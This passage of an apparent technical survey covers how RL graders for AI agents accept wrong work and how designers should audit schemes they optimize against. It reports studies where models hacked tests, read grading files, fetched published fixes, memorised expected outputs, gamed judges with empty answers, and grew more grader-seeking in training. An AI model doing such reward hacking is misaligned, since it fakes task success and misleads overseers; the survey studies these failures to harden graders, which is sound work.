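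Other pipelines check less. In *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026), a model rewrites the task, solution, tests and software container together. The system accepts the result if it passes some basic checks and the model's own solution earns full reward. The solution would earn full reward even if the tests accepted everything, or if the solution and tests shared the same misunderstanding. Imperfectly checked environments can still be useful, since training on 100 of them raised a model's success on one benchmark from 40.0% to 49.2%.

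### How often graders accept wrong work

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks in which an agent works at a command line. They told three leading models to pass each task's tests without solving the task, and showed them only the task description. The models passed in 4,848 attempts, and a judge model classified 75% of these as hacks. By this measure, 323 tasks (16%) were *hackable*, meaning an agent could earn full reward without doing the work. The researchers checked 49 of these tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge. They describe the graders in such benchmarks as typically hand-written, so 16% is not an error rate for model-written graders.

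Running the code gives stronger evidence than a judge's opinion. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the project's real fix when both ran on the same inputs. Rajan averaged the results for Sonnet 5.5 over three runs.

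| Attacker | Sees part of the real fix | Hackable tasks | Difference shows on a case the task describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the most cautious measure, because a patch can differ from the real fix and still be valid. The June 2026 version of the study reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. The November version corrects this to 22.4%, because the only passing patches on three of the 14 tasks originally counted were the real fix. Sonnet 5.5 also mistook correct solutions for exploits when it could not see the real fix, and they made up 31% of its passing "exploits".

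These rates show what a determined attacker can do, so Rajan also examined 873 patches by ordinary agents, taken from a public set of agent records. The set's creators had kept these records because their patches passed the tests, and had used them to train a coding model. Of the patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the task described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of all the patches to be wrong. In two other training sets, the rates of wrong patches were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled these cases, so the rates depend on the models' judgment.

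Careful maintenance doesn't remove every hackable task. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks, yet Rajan's attacker still hacked 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

### Faults that training uncovers

Training is a demanding test of graders and environments, because agents try many approaches and repeat whatever scores well. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine copies of one language model in 147 environments. Every one to three days, they searched 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for commands that read grading files or fetched published solutions, and for large groups of sessions with identical scores. They also reconstructed the work behind the three best scores in each environment.

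The team made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. For each kind of fix, the table counts the repositories that received at least one, so a repository can be counted in several rows.

| Fault | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Feedback, metadata or error messages reveal the answer or the hidden tests | 60 |
| The agent can recover a solution from files, project history or the network | 14 |
| Work meant to be written from scratch relies on an existing program | 15 |
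| The agent stores expected outputs instead of computing them | 2 |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| The reward favours unhelpful behaviour, such as passive play | 11 |
| The grader marks work wrongly, or the task is broken | 34 |
| A judge model times out or gives no verdict | 11 |
| Crashes and resource limits end sessions | 49 |
| Ungraded input ends the task | 24 |
| Repeated submissions earn new grades | 48 |
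| Agents interfere with each other's files or grading | 24 |
| The environment blocks honest work or hides results | 23 |
| Task lists are unstable or contain empty tasks | 3 |

Many of these are ordinary software faults, but they also affect what the agent learns. If a grader records a crash as a score of zero, training discourages whatever the agent was doing at the time.

When the team blocked one way of getting a solution, agents often found another. After the team removed later project history from one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project's published code or fix instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team also found finished solutions in 519 of the 2,698 tasks in a MiMo coding environment. It isn't clear whether those tasks had been through all of Xiaomi's checks.

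Constant answers, such as approving every file unread, can score well when most cases have the same correct answer. One environment tried to prevent this by multiplying the share of valid cases that the agent accepted by the share of invalid cases that it rejected. A constant answer then earns 1 × 0 = 0, but a coin flip earns ½ × ½ = ¼. Zarov and colleagues recommend Youden's J for such tasks:

$$J=\text{share of valid cases accepted}+\text{share of invalid cases rejected}-1.$$

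Both a constant answer and a coin flip have an expected J of zero. Before training, a verifier should run such trivial strategies through every grader and confirm that they score about zero.

### What each check misses

Checking that a correct solution passes the grader catches impossible tasks and unstable tests, but it doesn't test whether the grader rejects wrong work. It also covers only one way of solving the task. When Zhong and colleagues used a single correct solution to check repairs to one benchmark's grader, the check missed that a repair blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, because the solution didn't use that method.

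The opposite check requires known wrong solutions to fail. Both checks are necessary when a model repairs a grader. Rajan had a model write new tests to block confirmed hacks, and of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the real fix. In a run without that check, a judge model reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

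Auditors can easily produce wrong solutions by damaging correct ones. Rajan scaled, shuffled or truncated the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks, among other changes, and five graders accepted clearly wrong results. An agent instructed to attack the graders completed four of those five tasks but bypassed none of the graders. The damaged outputs revealed loose tolerances and fields that the graders never read. An agent looking for a complete shortcut can miss these flaws.

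*Fuzzing* generates such inputs automatically. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, compares a grader with a stricter version and examines the answers they disagree on. Deliberately faulty graders for mathematics, tool calls and code accepted 56% to 87% of wrong answers, while the strict versions accepted none. An existing mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 answers Ray had labelled wrong. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the task's rules. A checker for structured data rejected all 80 wrong inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so a verifier should also report what share of inputs the grader could process. Fuzzing covers only the kinds of mistake its author thought to generate, and Ray didn't train a language model using any of these graders.

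Adversarial solvers look for mistakes that nobody has listed. In Zhong and colleagues' *hacker-fixer loop*, a hacker model tries to pass without solving the task, a fixer model changes the grader to block the exploit, and a solver model checks that honest work still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or reaches a limit. It reduced a stronger attacker's success rate from 76% to 0% on KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-processor code. On 77 command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 39% to 17%, and attackers with hints from public reports still succeeded 39% of the time. The tested KernelBench tasks all share one grader, which may have made it easier to secure.

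The attacker should be able to read the grader's code. In 49 attempts at one KernelBench task, attackers without this access never found a weakness that attackers with access exploited twice. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also gives the attacker the code, but doesn't let it edit the grader. According to Rajan, this approach cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. Even a rate of zero would show only that the attackers tested failed within the number of attempts they had.

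Held-out tests measure whether success carries over to cases the agent has not seen. They work best when the new cases differ in more than surface details. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, an agent building a compiler stored the expected outputs of the public test programs. The held-out versions differed only in names and spacing, so the stored outputs matched all 518 of them. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Changing the structure of the test programs made 98.6% of the lookups fail.

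*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) separates genuine rules from shortcuts by renaming the objects in a task. Its tasks ask a model for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A grader that checks only the given trains will also accept a list naming each eastbound train. The researchers therefore rename all the trains and check the same answer again, and only a genuine rule still works. This test can't detect errors that survive the renaming. A held-out test also gradually becomes less useful if the designer keeps using it to choose changes.

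### Predicting which flaw training will find

Most of these checks examine the grader alone. But an agent can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the wrong answer that the grader accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure that they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Here N is the number of responses per training step, and p̂ is the share of the untrained agent's responses that contain a given pattern. The false-positive rate, FPR, is how often the judge accepts that pattern as correct. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time earns only 2.3, even though its false-positive rate is higher.

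Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against seven judges in 36 runs. In 12 runs, the model learned to exploit the judge with empty answers, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim to be correct. The first pattern of empty answer it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, whereas the pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six of those runs.

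Exploitation occurred only on hard tasks. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same task, and if the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted response pushes learning by

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of responses but only 0.7 when it accepts 64%, so an exploit matters most when honest attempts usually fail.

The method predicts which flaw training will exploit first, but training may later exploit a different one. It also covers only the 14 kinds of pattern that the researchers tested. The original model hardly ever produced these patterns, so the researchers first trained it on examples that contained them. In runs without this step, the model never learned to exploit the judge.

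### How much leaky graders matter

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much weak tests harm a model trained on them. Zhang trained copies of one small coding model on the same 250 tasks with different tests. One group used the original tests, about three per task, which let many wrong programs through. The other used about 100 extra tests per task. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance. After 400 steps, the group with stronger tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the unseen tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The differences in two other model families also stayed within the limit Zhang had set beforehand. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, though, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs.

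Other experiments found clear harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision. One faulty grader checked only whether the cited facts were enough to explain the decision, so the model learned to add irrelevant ones. The grader's average score reached 0.940, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact grader, quality rose to 0.871. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model, changing only the grader. The copy whose grader accepted lists produced them increasingly often. Renaming the objects during grading prevented this.

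| Study | What the grader wrongly accepts | Training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Various bugs that the tests miss | 1–1.5 billion parameters, 400 steps | Little or no loss on unseen tasks |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Explanations padded with irrelevant facts | 4 billion parameters, 150 steps | True quality fell |
| Helff and colleagues | Lists of examples in place of a rule | Two identical models, different graders | Shortcuts grew during training |
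| Lyu and colleagues | Empty answers | 1.5 billion parameters, 300 steps | Exploitation in 12 of 33 runs that started with examples of the patterns |

Part of the dispute is about random errors. If a grader reverses each verdict independently with probability ε, correct work gets an average reward of 1 − ε and wrong work gets ε. The difference, 1 − 2ε, is still 0.7 when 15% of verdicts are wrong, so training moves in the right direction but more slowly. Zhang reports that Plesner and colleagues found little loss from random errors up to this level. Zhang also describes work by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic errors could make training collapse.

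That distinction doesn't explain Zhang's own result, because weak tests accept the same wrong program every time. Model size and training length don't explain it either, since Lyu and colleagues' model was about as small and trained for fewer steps. A likelier explanation is that the harmful errors rewarded one strategy across many tasks, such as padding every explanation or listing examples for every rule. In Zhang's experiment, a bug that passed on one task usually didn't help on another, and the 55 wrong programs in the largest group were all different. The models made the same mistakes before training, and training didn't make those mistakes more common.

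Capability and training time could still matter for larger models, which can discover general strategies that small ones never try. In Helff and colleagues' tests, existing models produced 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. A verifier should therefore not assume the same 0.20-point difference for a leading model. When time is limited, it makes sense to fix flaws that a model can exploit for reward across many tasks before fixing isolated gaps in individual tests.

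### Models that favour the grader

Training can also change what a model tries to achieve. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that tries to help, so test scores can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents to give them different beliefs. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while the developer's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

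They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The figures show how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on questions of programming style. The experiment doesn't show that faulty graders caused the change, because the researchers didn't repeat the run with better ones. They did find that a different model responded more to the grader's supposed preferences after training that taught it to cheat on tests, with the average shift in its behaviour rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. Repairing a grader removes the reward for a particular exploit, but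 even a perfect grader doesn't penalise a model for seeking its approval.

Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 produced no shortcuts on the tasks where GPT-5-mini produced 84. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. A grader that was reliable for one model therefore needs a new audit before another model trains on it.

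## Accounting for a designer that optimizes against its tests

A designer, like an agent in training, finds a test's mistakes by optimizing against it. The designer proposes many schemes, keeps those that pass its tests and discards the rest. This makes a pass weaker evidence, even if the designer is not trying to deceive anyone.

### How search weakens a test

Suppose a test passes every good scheme and 1% of bad ones. If someone submits a single scheme that has an even chance of being good, a pass leaves only about a 1% chance that it is bad. Now suppose a designer generates 500 bad schemes, each with an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

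$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%.$$

The test is as accurate as before, but the designer submits only a scheme that it has seen pass.

Mixing in a few good schemes doesn't help much. If the designer also generates five good ones, about five bad ones pass alongside them, so a passing scheme is bad about half the time. A bad scheme is even more likely if the designer picks the highest scorer, because a flaw can raise the score, as probably happened with RegretFormer's revenue. Random error also inflates the highest score. If 500 schemes are equally good and the random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average.

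Variants of one scheme tend to pass or fail together, so real candidates are rarely independent, and a blind search is less likely to succeed. But a designer that gets feedback can use it to guide its search. Suppose a test has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers and reports the share that a submission gets right. A designer that knows nothing about the answers can submit 1,000 lists of random guesses, flip every answer in the lists that score below half, and then take the majority answer to each question. The combined list gets about 79% of the hidden answers right, but it will get only 50% right on new questions.

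### Bounds that cover a whole class

One remedy is to collect enough evidence to cover every scheme the designer might have tried. Suppose each sampled case shows exactly whether a scheme breaks a constraint there. A scheme that fails in more than a share p of cases passes N independent samples with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ. For K such schemes, chosen without seeing the samples, the chance that any of them passes is at most K times as large. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

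$$N\ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{p}.$$

With p = 0.1% and δ = 5%, 3,000 samples are enough for one scheme, 9,200 for 500 schemes, and 16,800 for a million. Covering a large search takes relatively few extra samples because N grows only with the logarithm of K.

Many classes contain infinitely many schemes, so K cannot be used for them. Learning theory replaces it with the *pseudo-dimension* d, which measures how flexibly the functions in a class can fit data. A class can fit a set of samples at will if we can choose a threshold for each sample so that the class contains a function for every possible pattern of results above and below the thresholds. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest such set.

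In a first-price auction, for instance, a winner earns its value minus its bid and a loser earns nothing. The table shows two samples, with highest rival bids of 0.2 and 0.5. Four combinations of value and bid produce all four patterns.

| Value | Bid | Payoff against 0.2 (threshold 0.2) | Payoff against 0.5 (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30, above | 0.30, above |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30, above | 0, below |
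| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15, below | 0.15, above |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0, below | 0, below |

*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) proves that no set of three samples allows this, so d = 2 even though a bidder can lie in infinitely many ways.

They use the pseudo-dimension to estimate how much an agent can gain by lying when the others are honest. For each of the n agents, they draw N samples of the other agents' types. They then look for the true type and the lie that together give the largest average gain over the samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest true average gain exceeds this estimate by at most

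$$\varepsilon=2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}}+2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}$$

for every mechanism in the class at once. This is called a *uniform* bound. It stays valid if the designer chooses its mechanism after studying the samples, because it already covers whichever one the designer picks.

The next table gives the number of samples needed for ε = 0.05 with ten agents and δ = 5%.

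| Pseudo-dimension d | Samples |
|---|---|
| 2 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 870,000 |
| 200 | 7.8 million |
| 2,000 | 75 million |

The number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to d. The printed constants appear to assume payoffs that span a range of 1, but the paper allows payoffs from −1 to 1, a range of 2. A cautious verifier would therefore double the ε that the bound gives for any sample size, and would need more than four times as many samples to reach the original ε.

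The size of d depends on both the designer's options and the agents'. In one common auction for advertising slots, the designer gives each bidder a weight and ranks the weighted bids. For this auction, d is at most of order n log n, so the designer can tune all the weights on the same samples. In a first-price auction for bundles of ℓ items, the bound on d is of order ℓ2^ℓ log n, which is over 400 times larger for ten items than for three.

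These bounds cover only sampling error. Someone still has to find the best lie on the samples, and a gradient search may miss it. The result also requires the agents' types to be independent. Balcan and colleagues published a version for correlated types that also averaged over the agent's own type. They retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that it ignored strategies that vary with the agent's type. Samples also can't bound the gain from lying against every possible combination of rival types, because a rare combination may never appear in them.

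### Why unrestricted code gets no useful bound

A program can contain a list of test cases and the result to produce for each, so for any set of samples and any pattern of results, some program fits. The pseudo-dimension of unrestricted code is therefore infinite, and the formula gives no bound at any sample size. A designer that has seen the samples could write a scheme that behaves well on those cases and rewards lying everywhere else.

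Limiting the program's length makes a bound possible again. There are fewer than 2^(B+1) programs of at most B bits, so the formula for K schemes applies with K = 2^(B+1). With p = 0.1% and δ = 5%, a payment formula of 200 characters from a 64-character alphabet needs about 835,000 samples, and a 10-kilobyte program needs about 55 million.

Anything the program loads counts towards its length, unless it was fixed before anyone drew the samples. A judge model with billions of parameters adds nothing to the length if its developers finished it before the samples were drawn and never tuned it on them. In that case only the designer's prompt counts, which is a good reason to prefer writing a short rubric for a fixed judge over training a new one.

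### Which safeguards survive unlimited search

A uniform bound holds however long the designer searches within the class it covers. Unlimited search also can't defeat a checker that accepts a scheme only if the scheme has the required property, such as a program that tests every row of a payment table or checks a formal proof. However many schemes the designer tries, one that lacks the property can pass only if the checker has a bug.

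Those bugs matter more when the designer searches hard. The price search in Liu and colleagues' repaired auctions can miss a narrow gap in the range of winning bids. A person designing a single auction would be unlikely to create such a gap, but an optimizer might find one if it raised revenue. Curry and colleagues write that deep-learning methods for designing auctions can relax hard guarantees in return for better results. With those methods, the verifier has to rely on safeguards that work only while the designer lacks certain information.

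A fresh test set is one such safeguard. The designer can use one set of samples during the search, and the verifier can keep another for testing the final scheme. The original 1% error rate then applies again, as long as the verifier tests only that scheme on the second set. If the scheme fails and the designer uses the result to improve it, the set is no longer fresh.

New samples don't help if the test itself is flawed. A scheme that passes because the attacker's search gets stuck will probably pass on new samples too. The verifier can instead use an attacker that works differently and that the designer never trained against, as the stronger search in You et al. was for RegretFormer. But once the designer sees the results, it can adapt to the new attacker too.

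Limiting the number of submissions also helps. If the test wrongly passes a bad scheme 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 9.6% after ten independent attempts and 99.3% after 500. The limit doesn't help if the designer has its own copy of the test, because it can then search privately and submit only a scheme that passes.

The number of samples required also depends on how much feedback the designer gets. If the designer learns only whether each scheme passed, and stops at the first pass, 9,200 samples are still enough for 500 submissions. Every reply before the first pass is a fail, so the designer can't use the replies to guide its search. If the verifier reports scores to a tenth of a percentage point, there are 1,001 possible replies to each submission. The last scheme could then be any of 1,001⁴⁹⁹, and the same formula requires about 3.45 million samples. This is a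 worst-case figure, but it is a strong argument for reporting only a pass or a fail.

### When the designer has its own interests

So far the designer has had no stake in the outcome beyond passing its tests. In 2004, Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions*, studied a designer that maximizes the expected value of

$$g(o)+\sum_i t_i,$$

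where g(o) is its own value for outcome o and t_i is agent i's payment. The agents' welfare doesn't appear in this objective. It matters only because agents must be willing to take part. Without that constraint, the designer could charge them without limit.

Automating such a designer is no harder than automating a benevolent one. Finding the best deterministic mechanism is again NP-complete, even if the designer cares only about payments, or cares only about the outcome and cannot use payments. Allowing randomized mechanisms again turns the problem into a linear program.

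The result can be truthful and still wasteful. Suppose a seller has no use for an item, and the only buyer values it at 10 or 4 with equal probability. A price of 4 always sells the item and earns 4. A price of 10 sells it half the time and earns 5 on average, so the seller chooses 10, and half the time the item goes unsold even though the buyer values it and the seller doesn't. Both prices are strategy-proof, and the buyer can refuse either, so both would pass a check of the incentive and participation constraints.

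A language model trained to write schemes that score well fits the same formula, with the test score in place of g. Agents in training may lack even the buyer's protection, because they usually can't refuse to take part.

### Operators that break their own rules

Conitzer and Sandholm assume that the designer will follow the mechanism it announces. Akbarpour and Li drop that assumption in *Credible Auctions* (2020). In their model, an auctioneer communicates privately with each bidder. A *safe deviation* breaks the rules, but what each bidder sees is consistent with the auctioneer having followed them. A mechanism is *credible* if the auctioneer prefers following the rules to every safe deviation.

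The second-price auction fails this test. If the winner bid $100, the auctioneer can charge $99 and pretend that somebody else bid that amount. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows its own bid and therefore what it should pay.

The checking bonus has the same weakness if the agents can't see each other's actions. When both check, the operator can falsely tell each agent that its partner skipped. The operator then pays nothing instead of 8 under the original bonus, and 4.2 instead of 8 under the repaired bonus, which pays 2.1 for checking alone. A flat payment of 2.1 for every check is credible because it depends only on the agent's own action.

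Akbarpour and Li's main result is a trilemma. An optimal auction, meaning one that maximizes the seller's expected revenue, can have any two of these properties but not all three:

- It is static, so that each bidder acts once, without knowing what the others did.
- It is strategy-proof.
- It is credible.

The first-price auction is the only auction that is both static and credible. Under some technical conditions, the ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, is the only one that is both strategy-proof and credible. Both set their minimum price to maximize revenue.

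The ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer doesn't know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose two bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, and one drops out at 0.6. The other's value is now equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If the auctioneer sells immediately, she earns 0.6. If she pretends that the rival is still bidding and raises the price to 0.7, the sale goes through only 75% of the time, so she earns 0.525 on average.

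This also limits the revelation principle. A direct mechanism collects every agent's type before choosing the outcome, which gives the operator the information it needs to cheat. A designer may therefore have to search over mechanisms with several rounds to find a credible one.

The trilemma applies to the sale of one item to bidders whose private values are independent and come from the same distribution, with only the winner paying. If losers may pay too, other static auctions become credible, including one in which everyone pays their bid. The model assumes that bidders don't share information with each other, and it doesn't cover secret deals between the seller and one bidder. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) defines a stricter standard, strong credibility, for such deals.

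Cryptography can avoid the trilemma in some cases. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) studies auctions in which any buyer can send messages to all participants, so the auctioneer no longer controls everything the participants see. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), later work achieves all three properties when buyers' values satisfy a regularity condition and the limits on who can win together are simple enough, such as "at most three winners". For more complicated limits, the same auction is not credible.

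### Proving properties of a secret rule

Verification usually requires the designer to publish its scheme, which can reveal private information such as a seller's costs. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how to avoid this disclosure with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

1. The designer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule without revealing it. It adds a proof that the hidden rule is strategy-proof and leaves no honest agent worse off for taking part.
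2. The agents check the proof and report their types.
3. The designer announces the outcome, with a proof that the hidden rule produces it from those reports.

In one example, a seller sets two secret prices, s₁ for the first half of the probability of getting an item and s₂ for the second half. A buyer who reports a value v gets nothing if v/2 < s₁. Otherwise, the buyer pays s₁ for a half chance of getting the item if v/2 < s₂, or s₁ + s₂ to get it for certain if v/2 ≥ s₂. This rule is truthful exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂. If s₁ = 6 and s₂ = 2, a buyer who values the item at 10 gets nothing by reporting honestly, but can claim a value of 12 and buy it for 8. The seller therefore has to prove that s₁ ≤ s₂ without revealing either price.

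To do this, the seller writes both prices in binary. It replaces each 0 with a random power of a public number g, and each 1 with a random power of another public number h, both modulo a large prime. The results look equally random, so the buyer learns nothing about the prices. To pass off a 0 as a 1 later, the seller would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer could solve it, so the scheme would then need to be based on a different hard problem.

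Canetti and colleagues prove that a protocol of this kind exists for any mechanism whose length and running time are within preset limits. The designer needs a formal proof of the claimed properties, for example in Lean. The guarantee relies on standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. It can fail with a small probability ε, and it holds only against designers whose computing power is below a chosen limit. Unlike an ordinary proof, it could therefore fail against an unlimited search, although raising the limit adds very little work for honest users.

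Secrecy also makes the verifier's job harder. The proof covers only the properties somebody thought to list, and outsiders can't read the rule and notice a fault the list omits, such as a second equilibrium in which everyone lies.

### A perfect scheme for the wrong objective

With every safeguard described here, the price of 10 would maximize the stated objective, give the buyer no reason to lie, and leave the seller no way to overcharge unnoticed. There would be nothing wrong with that price for a commercial seller.

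Now suppose a charity commissioned the rule to get spare medicine to patients, but someone specified "maximize revenue" because revenue was easy to measure. The rule then turns away half the patients while the medicine goes unused. No incentive check can detect this, because the checks use the scheme, the agents' payoffs and the stated objective, which are identical for the seller and the charity, so every check gives both the same result. Larger samples and formal proofs don't help, because the true objective isn't among their inputs.

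The missing information has to come from people who know what the scheme is for, and they may find it easier to judge outcomes than specifications. The charity might approve "maximize revenue" but would object at once to a patient going without medicine that nobody else will use. Reviewers should concentrate on cases where the optimized scheme and a simple alternative, such as the price of 4, produce different outcomes. In those cases the stated objective changed what happened to someone, so they are the most likely to show that the objective was wrong.

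## Monitoring the scheme after deployment

An approved scheme can stop working even if nobody changes its code. Suppose the files that the two agents review become longer, so that checking is worth −1.2 to an agent instead of −1. The flat payment of 2.1 per check no longer covers the difference, so both agents start to skip, and this soon appears in the log. The failure is harder to notice with the repaired bonus, which pays 4 each for mutual checking and 2.1 for checking alone. Two agents that both check still have no reason to stop, but an agent whose partner skips now earns 0.9 by checking and 1 by skipping, so mutual skipping is an equilibrium again. The agents may keep checking for months, until someone retrains one of them or adds a new agent that starts by skipping.

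Agents may also gain a shared channel or a longer memory, which makes it easier to take turns. The designer may revise the scheme in response to behaviour that an earlier version caused. After any of these changes, the agents or payoffs differ from those in the original tests.

### Watching reports and prices

Kang and Parkes (2006), in *Passive Verification of the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms in Open Environments*, designed a verifier for mechanisms whose code nobody can inspect, unlike Brânzei and Procaccia's verifier, which reads the mechanism itself. Their *passive verifier* is an intermediary that forwards the agents' reports, observes the outcome and payments, and can veto them before they take effect.

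For any given reports from the other agents, every strategy-proof mechanism gives an agent its best option from a fixed menu of outcomes and prices. The verifier therefore lists the outcomes and prices it has seen for each combination of the others' reports. It rejects the mechanism if one outcome appears at two prices, or if an agent's report implies that it would have preferred another entry on the list.

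Two auctions from Kang and Parkes's example each sell two identical items. In both, bidder 1 reports a value of 4 for one item and 9 for two.

| Auction | Bidder 2's reported value for one item | For two items | Bidder 2 wins | Bidder 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 9 | 1 item | 5 |
| Second | 5.5 | 10 | 2 items | 10 |

The problem shows only when the two auctions are compared. If bidder 2's second report is honest, the bidder paid 10 for two items worth 10 and gained nothing. If it had repeated its first report, it would have won one item for 5 and gained 0.5, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof. VCG would have charged 9 for the two items.

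Kang and Parkes prove that their verifier is *sound*, meaning that once it has seen all possible reports, it rejects every mechanism that isn't strategy-proof. It is also *complete*, meaning that it never rejects a strategy-proof mechanism. Both results hold even if the agents lie.

Until the verifier has seen every combination of reports, a clean record may mean only that no revealing pair has occurred. Suppose four bidders have ten equally likely types each, and the mechanism may treat the bidders differently. There are 10,000 combinations of reports, and after 10,000 auctions about 37% of them will not have occurred. Rare types take much longer to appear, and a passive verifier can't submit reports to fill the gaps.

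The veto makes partial coverage more useful. If an agent's true type has already occurred with the same reports from the others, the agent can't gain by lying in any auction the verifier allows, because the verifier would block an outcome that was better for the agent than the one from reporting truthfully. The designer can also speed up coverage by declaring which reports affect an agent's price. In a second-price auction, only the highest rival bid matters, so the verifier needs 10 lists for these four bidders instead of 1,000.

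The method assumes finitely many types and a fixed, deterministic mechanism. If the designer changes a price between two auctions, the verifier may reject the mechanism even though both versions are strategy-proof. Each revision therefore needs a version number and a new record, and coverage restarts from zero.

An intermediary can also catch an operator that breaks its own rules. If it sees that both agents checked but each received 2.1 instead of 4, it knows the operator underpaid them.

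### Estimating regret from behaviour

The passive verifier takes each report as a statement of the agent's payoffs. Where agents make no such reports, a monitor has to infer the payoffs from behaviour. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews a method that Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos published in 2015 for repeated auctions. Suppose a bidder has a fixed value v and an average regret of at most r. For any alternative bid z, let Δx(z) be how much more often the bidder won than it would have with z, and Δp(z) how much more it paid on average. Then

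$$v\,\Delta x(z)-\Delta p(z)\ \ge\ -r.$$

Each alternative bid rules out some pairs of v and r, and the pairs that remain are consistent with the data.

The same reasoning can detect drifting payoffs in the checking scheme. Let k be the amount by which checking is worse than skipping before any payment, originally 2. Under the flat payment of 2.1, an agent that checks 90% of files has regret of at least 0.1(2.1 − k) compared with always checking, and at least 0.9(k − 2.1) compared with always skipping. If its regret is at most 0.02, k lies between 1.90 and 2.12. If the agent later checks only 10% of files, the same limit on regret puts k between 2.08 and 2.30. Since this range excludes the original value of 2, either k has risen or the agent is learning less well.

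In this example, the agent has no regret whatever it does if k is exactly 2.1, so an analyst who is free to choose the payoff can make any behaviour look regret-free. When the agent has more possible actions, there are usually fewer payoffs that allow this, but some may remain.

### Auditing for collusion

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, use a similar calculation to audit sellers that set prices by algorithm. They don't look for an agreement. They test whether each seller's prices are close to the best response to the market it faced. Their statistic is *calibrated regret*, another name for swap regret:

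$$R^T(c)=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{p\sim\pi^t}\Big[(\sigma(p)-c)\,x^t(\sigma(p))-(p-c)\,x^t(p)\Big].$$

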